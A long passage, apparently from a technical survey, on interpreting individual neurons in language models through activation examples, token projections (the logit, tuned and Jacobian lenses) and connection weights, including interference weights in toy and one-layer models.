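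A human expert used the same passages to describe 100 neurons and could revise each description to raise its score. The automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55. Because the scoring model had been trained on automatic descriptions, Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with a larger Llama model that had no such training. The averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The automatic descriptions still scored higher, but the scores depend on which model does the predicting.

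It also depends on the choice of passages. Because 20 of the 25 come from the extreme, a description can score well by separating the neuron's strongest passages from random text, even if it is wrong about everything in between. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and say that some behaviour they wanted to understand depended on activations below the top range. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

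### Gated neurons and their four sign combinations

Separating positive from negative activations isn't enough for a gated neuron, because each sign can arise in two ways. Suppose the gate response is 1 and the input response is 0.74. Swish(1) is 0.73, so the activation is 0.54. If the gate response is −1 and the input response is −2, Swish(−1) is −0.27 and the activation is again 0.54. Both responses have changed sign, but the neuron writes the same amount. An average over positive activations would merge these two cases, and an average over all activations would also let positive and negative values cancel.

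GLUScope avoids this by keeping separate records for the four combinations of gate sign and input sign. Gerstner and Schütze illustrate the benefit with neuron 9634 in the last layer of their OLMo model. Its write vector closely matches the unembedding of "again", while both of its read vectors point in roughly the opposite direction. Gerstner and Schütze expected the gate and input values to share a sign most of the time, and the activation to be mostly positive, because the read vectors are so similar.

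The recorded activations contradicted this. The neuron often activated negatively, with a positive gate response and a negative input response. In the strongest of these cases, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". When both responses were positive, the top examples had no visible pattern. One was on "door" and another on the last token of "volcanoes".

The clear pattern appeared when both responses were negative. In these cases, "again" was often the correct next word or a plausible one, as after "once". Since the read vectors point away from "again", both responses turn negative when "again" is already prominent in the stream. Their product is positive, so the neuron makes "again" even more likely.

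These activations are small because Swish never falls below about −0.28. When the gate response is negative, the activation can be at most about 0.28 times the size of the input response, while a positive gate response has no such limit. Gerstner and Schütze point out that an ordinary list of the largest activations would have missed the one combination that made sense. Transluce's lists could have the same problem, because they separate activations only by their final sign. However, Gerstner and Schütze describe a single hand-picked neuron and don't show how many others behave like this.

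### One neuron, several corpora

Even when the activations are complete, the meaning a person sees in a neuron's top examples can depend on the corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues made this criticism in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of an older Google model that represents text but isn't designed to continue it. They collected the sentences that gave individual neurons their highest values in several corpora. A neuron often seemed to encode a single simple concept in one corpus but something else in another. Random directions in the same space looked just as meaningful as the neurons.

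Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and to the fact that any common corpus covers only a small part of possible English. Similar sentences lie close together in the space, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble each other. In a different corpus, a different group of similar sentences will be at the extreme. However, they also found evidence that some directions keep their meaning across corpora.

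Also, their "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT's final layer produces for a marker at the start of the text, rather than hidden units of an MLP. No activation function acts on these coordinates one by one, so there is less reason to expect them to be meaningful individually. An MLP neuron should do better than a random direction, but the explanation in terms of neighbouring sentences still applies to it, as it does to anything that ranks texts by a single number.

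Neo and colleagues give two reasons why their work on next-token neurons may avoid the illusion. First, a neuron that promotes one particular token should behave more consistently than a typical polysemantic neuron. Second, they used the Pile, a corpus assembled from many smaller datasets, and the strongest prompts for each neuron and attention head came from at least two of these datasets. They concede that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text. Transluce's corpus, which mixes conversations and web pages, offers similar partial protection.

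Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) reported a more recent parallel to the random-direction result in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They applied sparse autoencoders to trained models and to models with random weights. In many settings, common quality measures and automatic explanations failed to distinguish the two. They studied autoencoder features, not neurons, but their result is a reason for caution with both. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so if its units receive good explanations, the patterns must come from the text or from the explaining model.

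### How much of a neuron's effect lies at the top

Top-activating examples would be a reasonable summary of a neuron if most of its effect on the network's output came from its highest activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set each neuron's activation to zero and measured how the accuracy and loss changed on each image in the ImageNet validation set. They then ranked the images by the neuron's original activation and calculated what share of its total effect came from the top-ranked images, counting helpful and harmful effects alike.

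| Images included, from the highest activation down | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.258% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.522% |
| Top 2% | 10.22% |
| Top 10% | 31.42% |
| Top half | 77.46% |

An image in the top 15 has nearly nine times the effect of an average image, but 15 images are so few that together they account for almost none of the total effect. The effect is more concentrated in later layers, where the top tenth of images accounts for 39% of the total, compared with 12% in the first layer.

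The images further down the ranking can also show different things from the top ones. One neuron activated most strongly on snow and skiing and less strongly on dogs and similar animals, so a description based only on the top images would leave out the dogs.

These percentages may not carry over to language models. If a neuron in a language model barely activates on most tokens, its effect could be much more concentrated in its highest activations. Still, Transluce's experience with behaviour that depends on lower activations suggests that the problem extends beyond images.

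Oikarinen and Weng address this by describing a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts, fitted to its whole range of activations. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, this raised the average correlation between predicted and real activations from 0.19, for the best earlier method, to 0.38. They also replaced the real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's performance, on a scale where 0 is no better than using the neuron's average activation and 1 is perfect. The new descriptions scored 0.07 and the best earlier ones 0.02. Using the full range helps, but even descriptions with several concepts leave most of a neuron's effect unexplained. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that many neurons have no short description.

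### Testing the best-rated explanations

For language models, the most direct check is an audit of OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. Bills and colleagues had reported that the vast majority of the 307,200 explanations scored poorly, but more than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, meaning GPT-4's predictions closely followed the real activations. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of these high-scoring explanations and treated each as a claim that the neuron activates on everything the explanation describes and on nothing else.

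To test the first half of the claim, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each into a sentence. Of the strings that fitted, 64% activated the neuron (the precision). For example, a neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. To test the second half, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and found that 50% of them fitted the explanation (the recall).

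The recall figure may somewhat understate the quality of the explanations, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while the explanations were written to describe the strongest activations. If a neuron also responded weakly to unrelated words, its explanation would lose recall even if it described the strongest activations correctly. The threshold doesn't explain the low precision, because zero is as lenient as possible for that measure, and more than a third of the strings still failed to exceed it.

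They also explain how a poor explanation can earn a high score. For example, a neuron might fire only on "2000" but be given the explanation "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used ten passages, five with top activations and five chosen at random. If "2001" appears in one passage in a thousand, the five random passages have only about a 0.5% chance of including it. The explanation will therefore almost always get a perfect score, although half of what it covers is wrong. Transluce's scoring also relies on top passages and five random ones, so the same objection applies to its higher scores.

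Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affected the model's behaviour as their explanations implied. In one task, the model completes "The capital of Canada is". If certain neurons carry the location, copying in their activations from a run about another country should change the answer to that country's capital. The tasks covered concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together accounted for 27% of OpenAI's explanations. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random, though neurons with explanations about numbers did somewhat better than random ones.

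Huang and colleagues got far better results when they ranked neurons by how closely their activations tracked the relevant tokens in the test inputs, without using any explanation. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect. The activations therefore contained information about which neurons mattered, and GPT-4 lost most of it when it turned a few top passages into a phrase. In later layers, though, changing neurons had an effect only when Huang and colleagues did so across several layers at once, and they found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

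A strong activation doesn't guarantee an effect. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes an attention-layer component that is highly active on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs but usually makes no difference when a personal pronoun comes before the verb. The component helps decide which earlier tokens the model attends to, so it matters only if the earlier text contains something for it to match. Similarly, an MLP neuron can be active without effect if nothing downstream responds to what it writes.

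More recent work therefore combines a neuron's activation with an estimate of its effect. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. To score each neuron, they multiplied the change in its activation between phrases such as "The parents" and "The parent" by a gradient, which estimates how much the neuron affects the choice between "are" and "is". When they fixed every MLP neuron except the 200 or so with the highest scores at its average activation, the model kept almost all of its preference for the correct verb. When they fixed only those 200, the model lost almost all of that preference.

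Arora and colleagues also found small groups of neurons for individual steps of reasoning, such as going from a city to its state, and could change the model's output by steering them. These results are good evidence against the suspicion that neurons are the wrong units for causal explanation. They don't make the written descriptions that Huang and colleagues tested any more credible, because Arora and colleagues chose neurons by calculation rather than by description. Their method isn't purely activation-based, since the gradient it uses depends on all the weights between the neuron and the output.

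## Whether token lists remain meaningful inside the network

Input token weights use embeddings, which make up the whole residual stream only before the first layer, and output token weights use unembeddings, which the model applies only after the last. Both can be computed for a neuron in any layer, but tokens may be the wrong labels for what a neuron in layer 20 of 48 reads and writes. Earlier layers may have reused the direction of the "bank" embedding for something else, and later layers may convert what the neuron writes before it reaches the output.

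### The logit lens

In 2020 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist applied GPT-2 XL's unembedding to the residual stream after each layer, skipping the remaining layers. The post, *interpreting GPT*, called this the logit lens. The top tokens were sometimes nonsense in the earliest layers, then shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. By the middle layers, the model's final choice usually ranked high. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top token at one layer was "oreceptor", and in later layers it became the correct "oregressive".

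Nothing in the architecture guarantees that token lists remain meaningful inside the network. Each layer could rotate the whole stream, which would preserve all the information but make the unembedding produce meaningless token lists from the intermediate vectors. Nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why trained models don't do this. Each layer adds to the stream, so leaving a vector unchanged requires no learning, while rotating it does. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights. Two changes of size 1 add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, while a single change of size 2 adds 4, so the penalty favours many small steps in the same direction.

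The results were worse for input token weights. Most of the resemblance to the input token disappeared after the first layer, whereas Nostalgebraist had expected early layers to resemble it and later ones to turn gradually into the prediction. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257 tokens, better than chance but far from the top of a list. Some tokens lasted longer, including "plasma" in a passage where the model later had to repeat the word.

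The logit lens also tests the whole residual stream rather than any one neuron. The stream is a sum of contributions from thousands of components, and it can correspond clearly to a token even if most of the individual write vectors do not.

### From the stream to the weights

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, argued that if the stream makes sense in terms of tokens, then so should the weights that read it. Write E for the matrix whose columns are the token vectors, and E′ for a matrix that undoes it, so that EE′ is the identity. Leaving aside layer norm and the bias, and treating vectors as rows, a neuron's pre-activation is

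r · x = (rE′ᵀ) · (xE)

The first factor contains the weight that the neuron applies to each token's logit-lens score, and the second, xE, contains those scores for the stream.

In practice, Dar and colleagues replace the exact inverse with the transpose of E, which turns the first factor into rE, the input token weights without the layer-norm gain. They do this because people can read only the top of a list, and the top tokens under the exact inverse represent the whole vector badly. For a large vocabulary of random vectors, the transpose would be almost an exact inverse, up to scale. Trained embeddings are not random, but the transpose worked adequately in GPT-2 Medium.

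This derivation implies that the input list shows both which current tokens activate the neuron and which emerging predictions do, since xE scores candidates for the next token. A neuron with "bank" at the top of its list may respond when the current token is "bank" or when the model is starting to predict it as the next token.

To test the projections, Dar and colleagues ran GPT-2 Medium on 60 film reviews. After each layer, they counted how many of the top 100 tokens in the residual stream's projection were also among the top 100 for at least one of the layer's most active weight vectors. The overlap was higher than for a randomly chosen stream vector, and they concluded that active weights mirror the stream "at least to some extent".

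Another test compared two copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. Matching the raw weights of one copy to those of the other produced no visible pattern. When both sets of weights were first projected onto the shared vocabulary, each layer tended to match the same layer in the other copy. This match would be hard to explain if the projections were noise.

Other results were mixed. Dar and colleagues fine-tuned the top three layers of GPT-2 Small to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then projected the weight changes onto the vocabulary. Most kinds of weights had shifted along words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence", but the MLP write vectors had not. A likely reason is that the fine-tuned model passes its final vector to a classifier instead of the unembedding, so training no longer rewards writing towards words. In another test, they used the vocabulary to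 map one model's stream into another model without any training. Only 3 of 11 attempts worked, reaching about 70% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 50%.

### Tied and untied embeddings

Dar and colleagues worked mostly on GPT-2, which uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so their tests can't show whether a direction matches a token's embedding or its unembedding. Many smaller models still use one matrix for both. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and SmolLM2 as examples, and includes DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 2 among the models with separate matrices.

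In an untied model, a token's input and output vectors point in almost unrelated directions. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, measured the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was 0.012 in an untied 1-billion-parameter OLMo model and −0.001 in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Even after they fitted the best linear map from one OLMo matrix to the other, the average reached only 0.574.

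Projecting a write vector with the embedding matrix of such a model therefore gives a list with almost no relation to the neuron's direct effect on the logits. Read vectors need two lists, one from each matrix. The embedding list shows which current tokens push the neuron towards firing, and the unembedding list shows which predictions do. The "again" neuron from GLUScope, for example, needs the unembedding list because it responds to predictions of "again".

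With tied embeddings there is only one list, which mixes the input and output meanings. The shared matrix also resembles an output matrix more than an input matrix. Lopardo and colleagues compared the matrix of a tied OLMo model with both matrices of the untied one, fitting a linear map each time, and found an average similarity of 0.719 with the output matrix and 0.525 with the input matrix. (The two models were trained on different versions of the same dataset, but GPT-Neo and Pythia, which share their training data, gave a similar result.) This bias seems to arise because the output end produces much larger gradients early in training. When Lopardo and colleagues scaled up the gradients from the input end, the bias shrank.

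The first layers of a tied model receive token vectors shaped mainly for prediction. This probably makes raw embeddings a worse guide to what the next layers read, although Lopardo and colleagues didn't test individual neurons.

### Embeddings after the first MLP

One repair for the input list is to replace each raw embedding with the vector that the first layer makes of it. In the simplest version, which leaves out attention, the new vector is

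e′(t) = e(t) + MLP₁(LN(e(t)))

where MLP₁ is the first layer's MLP. The input token weight for a later neuron then becomes (e′(t) ⊙ g) · r. It still needs no corpus, only one pass through a single MLP for each token in the vocabulary.

The best evidence for this repair comes from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), which compared five existing copies of GPT-2 Medium that differed only in their random seeds and looked for neurons that fired on the same inputs in every copy. The most common kind was the unigram neuron, which fires almost only when the current token is one particular word or part of a word. Most of these were in the first two layers.

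A common word can have four tokens, with or without a capital letter and with or without a leading space, and some unigram neurons respond to some of these versions more than others. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that embeddings may not hold all the information the model needs about a token, and that early neurons add the rest to form an "extended" embedding. A third-layer neuron that reads the added part would have a small weight on the raw embedding and a large one on e′(t).

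Like the raw-embedding list, this repair leaves out what attention adds. It also stops after the first layer, although Gurnee and colleagues found unigram neurons in the second layer too. Running each token through more layers would include those neurons, but the more layers a token passes through without context, the less it resembles anything the model normally processes.

### Kurtosis, skew and depth

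Every write vector has a top 30, even one that points nowhere in particular. Before interpreting a list, then, a researcher needs to know whether its top tokens stand out from the rest of the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues measured this in all five copies of GPT-2 Medium. They took the cosine similarity between a neuron's write vector and every token's unembedding, then described the shape of the resulting distribution with two statistics. If c is the similarity for a token, μ the mean over the vocabulary and σ the standard deviation, then

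kurtosis = mean of ((c − μ) / σ)⁴

skew = mean of ((c − μ) / σ)³

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3 and a skew of 0. Kurtosis is very sensitive to a few extreme tokens because it raises each token's distance from the mean to the fourth power. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens whose similarities follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.03. Moving 20 of them to 0.3 raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 6.5 and the skew from 0 to about 0.37. Moving them to −0.3 instead gives the same kurtosis and a skew of about −0.37.

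Gurnee and colleagues distinguish three kinds of neuron by the distribution of their effects on token logits. A prediction neuron has high kurtosis and positive skew, so it raises the logits of a small set of tokens and leaves most others about the same. One example promotes the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which usually stand for years. A suppression neuron has high kurtosis and negative skew, so it lowers the logits of a small set, such as tokens that contain an opening bracket. A partition neuron has high variance because it raises or lowers the logits of most of the vocabulary. One example raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

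From about halfway through GPT-2 Medium, prediction neurons become steadily more common. Near the very end, the balance shifts abruptly towards suppression neurons. This pattern appeared in all five copies of the model and mostly held in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia has untied embeddings, so tied embeddings can't explain the pattern.

Geva and colleagues' results favoured the top of a neuron's list, but in the last few layers the tokens that show its function may be at the bottom. A suppression neuron's activations can also mislead, because it fires far more often when the next token is one of those it suppresses. Someone who looked only at the top passages for a neuron that suppresses years would see that years came next, and might conclude that it predicts them. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that such a neuron fires when a year is plausible but uncertain,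 and that many prediction and suppression neurons together produce a better-calibrated guess.

Kurtosis measures whether a few tokens stand out, but those tokens may be unrelated. It is still a useful filter because it needs no human judgement, and ROTATE also uses it. Low kurtosis is harder to interpret. Entropy neurons, for example, have an important effect although they favour almost no tokens. In the first half of a model, low kurtosis could mean that neurons write things that no single word describes, or that they write information about words in a form the unembedding can't decode until later layers convert it.

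### Learning a translation for each layer

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) gives plenty of evidence for such conversion. The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even though that model has tied embeddings. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers, the opposite of what nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2.

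Belrose and colleagues identify two problems. The logit lens treats the contribution of all later layers as zero, but those layers may add something substantial on average, which the model can rely on as a constant. The directions in which the stream varies most also drift from layer to layer, and they often change sharply at the last one. The tuned lens corrects for both by learning a matrix A and a constant vector b for each layer:

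tuned lens(x) = logit lens(Ax + b)

Training adjusts A and b so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The resulting predictions were more accurate than the logit lens's and had much less systematic bias towards particular tokens. A translation learned for one layer usually worked almost as well on nearby layers, which suggests that most of the drift is gradual.

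The natural way to correct a neuron's output token list would be to multiply its write vector by A before computing the token weights. The constant b would drop out, because it is the same whatever the neuron writes. But this correction may change little in the early layers, where it is most needed. In Anthropic's chat model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in roughly the first third of the layers came almost entirely from b. The matrix A had almost no effect there, so a neuron's corrected list would be nearly the same as its original one.

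### The Jacobian lens

That finding comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. The paper replaces the plain unembedding with the Jacobian lens, a map averaged over data. The tuned lens learns to estimate the model's final prediction from the residual stream, so it can pick up on correlations. The Jacobian lens instead measures how a small change to the stream affects the model's output.

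A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it gives the change in each coordinate of the final stream for a tiny change in each coordinate of the stream at an earlier layer. The researchers calculate it by running the model on text and working backwards from the end. They do this for 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, and average over the position of the change and over the positions where its effects appear, which can be the same position or any later one. The result is one matrix J for each layer, and

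Jacobian lens(x) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jx))

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final normalisation. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves every vector unchanged. Applied to a neuron, the method turns the output token weight into (Jw ⊙ g) · u(t), which includes an average of the indirect effects that the ordinary formula omits.

In the toy model from earlier, suppose a neuron writes (0, 0, 1), which matches only token C. In half of all contexts a later layer leaves this vector unchanged, and in the other half it replaces it with (2, 0, 0). J averages the two cases, turning (0, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 0.5), which gives scores of 1 for A, 0.6 for D, 0.5 for C and 0 for B. The new list correctly puts A first, but it describes a blend that doesn't occur in any single context. It is also no longer purely weight-based, since J depends on the texts used to calculate it.

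The researchers compared the three lenses on prompts where the model has to infer a concept that appears in neither the question nor the answer. On one prompt, the model had to infer "Mars" to answer "red". The Jacobian lens's top token was "color" in earlier layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" but gave only fragments such as "vah" before 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens's top token was "red" from 38% onwards. The tuned lens came last overall at finding the hidden concept, while the Jacobian lens was best on all six sets of prompts, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two.

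The Jacobian lens also did better in tests that changed the residual stream. On multi-step problems, removing its direction for the hidden concept changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' direction for it. However, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token.

The paper compares neurons' read and write vectors with the Jacobian lens's direction for each token. It tests whether a neuron's closest match is one of these directions or the weight vector of a neuron in an adjacent layer, with equal numbers of each as candidates. The share that matched a token direction rose from about 15% in the early layers to between 60% and 65% in the middle ones. Chance would give 50%, so the share in the middle layers is moderate. In a related comparison using features from sparse autoencoders, neurons' read vectors aligned most with token-like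 directions in the early part of this middle range, and their write vectors did so in the later part.

Many directions in the stream have a clear function but no matching word. For example, the top tokens for features representing the loop variable in code and section headings in academic papers had nothing to do with what those features responded to. At any one layer, combinations of the lens's strongest token directions explained at most 10% of the variance in the stream beyond what random directions explained. The lens also has only one direction per token, so a concept such as blackmail appears as "black".

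### Which list to use at which depth

The boundaries in the table are approximate. The fractions come mainly from GPT-2 Medium and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the failures on BLOOM and GPT-Neo show that each model needs to be checked separately.

| Depth | Tokens for the read vector | Tokens for the write vector |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Raw embeddings are reliable for the current token's own contribution | No list is reliable |
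| Rest of the first third | Embeddings after the first MLP are the better choice, but become less reliable with each layer | No list is reliable, including the Jacobian lens's |
| First third to about halfway | The Jacobian lens's token directions | The Jacobian lens |
| About halfway to the last few layers | The Jacobian lens's token directions | The ordinary list if its kurtosis is high, otherwise the Jacobian lens |
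| Last few layers | Unembeddings, which show the predictions the neuron responds to | The ordinary list, read from both ends |

The gap in the first third of the layers may not be permanent. Anthropic's researchers say they can't tell whether those layers contain nothing that corresponds to a word the model could output, or whether their lens fails to detect what is there. Until someone settles this, activations are better evidence of what an early neuron responds to, and its effects are easier to study through the later neurons that read its output.

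## Whether large connections between neurons do anything

A researcher reads the connection lists in OpenAI's files for GPT-2 XL by looking up what each listed neuron does. If the strongest upstream neurons fire on the names of months and the strongest downstream neurons promote years, the neuron between them is probably related to dates.

This works only if the model uses its strongest connections. A connection list, like a token list, always has a top ten, whether or not it means anything. For example, a neuron in the twentieth layer of GPT-2 XL has 121,600 neurons upstream. If their write vectors pointed in random directions in the 1,600-dimensional stream, their cosine similarities with its read vector would have a standard deviation of 1/√1600 = 0.025, and the ten highest would still be around 0.1. Trained vectors aren't random, but top similarities barely above 0.1 may be due to chance.

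A much stronger connection can also do nothing. The two neurons may never fire together, for example because one responds to Python code and the other to French recipes. Even if they do, the downstream neuron may stay below its threshold, or another component may cancel the effect, as in the earlier toy model.

### Three signals in two dimensions

A model that sends many signals through few dimensions can't avoid creating connections that serve no purpose. Suppose three neurons in an early layer each send a signal to a different neuron in a later layer, through a stream with two dimensions. The best the model can do is space three directions evenly, 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each early neuron writes one of these directions, and the later neuron it signals reads the same one.

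Each early neuron has a connection weight of 1 to its partner and −0.5 to each of the other two later neurons. Of the nine connections, the three between partners perform the task, and the other six exist only because there are too few dimensions to keep the pairs separate.

When the first early neuron fires alone, with an activation of 1, its partner receives 1 and the other two later neurons each receive −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero, so the unintended connections have no effect. But if the first two early neurons fire together, each partner receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half the correct signal. This arrangement can still work if the signals rarely occur together.

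With five signals evenly spaced in the same two dimensions, neighbouring directions are 72° apart. Each early neuron then has unintended weights of 0.31 to two later neurons and −0.81 to another two. The −0.81 connections are the largest after the intended one, although ReLU removes their effect when only one signal is present. The 0.31 connections would activate the wrong neurons unless those neurons had a bias of −0.31 or lower, and a bias of −0.31 would also cut the correct signal from 1 to 0.69.

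Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a model of this kind to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. Any arrangement of 100 unit vectors in 20 dimensions produces unintended weights. The squares of all 10,000 dot products must add up to at least 100²/20 = 500, and the 100 intended ones, of each vector with itself, contribute only 100. The other 9,900 must contribute at least 400, so their root-mean-square size is at least 0.2.

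When Olah and colleagues trained a second copy of the model from a different random seed, the intended weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights were unrelated between the two. The intended weights were also the largest in this simple model. They then gave a model a harder task, in which each output depended on several inputs, and packed 128 features into 16 dimensions. The intended and interference weights now overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them. They present all of this work as preliminary.

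They also distinguish two definitions of interference. The first is based on the difference between each weight and the value it would have if the model had enough dimensions, so a single weight can be partly real and partly noise. The second is based on how the model's loss (its prediction error) changes when the weight is removed. The second is easier to apply to a real language model, where nobody knows the ideal values.

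### A one-layer language model

Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson of Anthropic studied this question in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). Their transformer has one layer, with a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, 1,024 ReLU neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They trained its 2.9 million parameters on about 98 million tokens of English and code. It has no layer norm or biases, so its virtual weights are exact products of matrices.

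Because the neurons were polysemantic, Turner and colleagues replaced them with a transcoder of 4,096 features. They then calculated the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. These weights fall into six families. "Token" in the table includes the token's position in the text, which has its own vector.

| Family | What each weight describes |
|---|---|
| Tokens to logits | The direct effect of the current token on a logit |
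| Tokens to features | The effect of the current token on a feature's input |
| Tokens through attention to logits | The effect on a logit of a token that a head attends to |
| Tokens through attention to features | The effect on a feature's input of a token that a head attends to |
| Features to logits | The effect of an active feature on a logit |
| Attention scores | How strongly a head at one token attends to another |

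These weights reproduce the original model exactly when the transcoder's error is added back at each token. Each pair now has its own weight, so there are about 331 million weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters.

The model has only one layer, so none of the six families connects one hidden unit with another, and the results apply to connections between neurons only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable, because those connections also pass through a residual stream with too few dimensions. Interference is probably a bigger problem for neurons, since a polysemantic neuron's connection can be useful for one of its features and interference for another.

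### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measure each weight in two ways. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight. For a weight w that connects a source with activation s to the logit of a token with output probability p, it is

effectiveness = ½ × w² × mean of [ s² × p × (1 − p) ]

The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero when a token is nearly impossible or nearly certain, because a small push on its logit then hardly changes the probabilities. Suppose s is 1. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of about 0.0000045. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 20% has an effectiveness of 0.08, nearly 18,000 times as much.

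Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the researchers remove the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score. For the same kind of connection it is

helpfulness = mean of [ log(1 − p × (1 − e^(−sw))) + c ]

where c is sw if the token really comes next and 0 if it doesn't. For a positive weight, the logarithm is negative, because raising one token's probability lowers all the others. Only c can make up for this. A positive weight to a token that never comes next is therefore always harmful.

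Turner and colleagues estimated the effectiveness of all 331 million weights over about 537 million tokens. Estimating helpfulness takes much more data, because a single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others. They measured it mostly on samples of weights, over a billion tokens.

### From "IN" to "utions"

The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in capitals, where the model must predict the final "E" after "IN". The direct path from the current token and position adds most to the logit of "Mrs", attention adds most to "ely", and the MLP adds most to "ATION". "E" ranks first overall because it is the only continuation that scores fairly well on all three paths to the output.

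The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit is the one to "utions". Because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set, this weight can only make predictions worse. Training would not have favored a large value if each virtual weight could vary independently. The weight does little damage because the other paths lower the logit for "utions". Its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN".

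Ranking the same weights by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible upper-case endings. A weight's size is a poor guide to its effectiveness. The median weight from "IN" is about a third of the largest, but the median effectiveness is 1/10,000 of the highest.

This example involves only tokens and logits, so badly chosen features cannot explain it. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is also the kind of number that a token list ranks, because it is an output token weight with an embedding in place of the write vector.

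### The Chinese-text feature

Large weights are often useful. For one transcoder feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights promote the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, while the most negative ones suppress Latin-script tokens such as "European". These weights are very helpful, and ranking them by effectiveness instead of size changes the list very little.

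Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights promote Arabic-script tokens and are ineffective or harmful. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down, but some of the most harmful weights still rank among the helpful ones. Across the model, Turner and colleagues found both helpful and harmful weights at every size, including large ones.

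Effectiveness is a better guide to helpfulness at the extreme. In a sample of 1,111 weights from all six families, the ineffective weights had almost no effect on the loss, the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective ones were all helpful. In each family, the most helpful weight lowered the loss at least ten times as much as the most harmful weight raised it.

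### Removing the ineffective weights

If most virtual weights are idle, deleting them should not make the model much worse. Turner and colleagues removed weights one after another, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. Before any removal, the loss was 3.38 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms).

| Share of weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
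|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

A loss increase of 0.011 nats raises the model's perplexity by about 1%, and an increase of 0.070 nats raises it by about 7%. Removing the smallest weights first instead increased the loss more at every level.

So the great majority of connections in this model can be removed with little loss of performance, but the remaining 15% of the 331 million is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1%, roughly the original number of parameters, hurt performance badly.

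A better filter probably wouldn't solve this. In a larger sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. But Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.4% of weights would preserve 90% of the benefit, and the most helpful 13.6% would preserve 99%. They suspect that the problem is the choice of units, and that the same model could have far fewer useful connections if described in units other than individual tokens and transcoder features.

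### Weighting connections by data

Effectiveness already combines a weight with records of when the model uses it. This suggests a method between the two main approaches, which keeps the virtual weights but multiplies each by a statistic from real text. Anthropic's researchers did this in 2025 for transcoder features in larger models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found that many virtual weights connected features that never fired together in millions of tokens.

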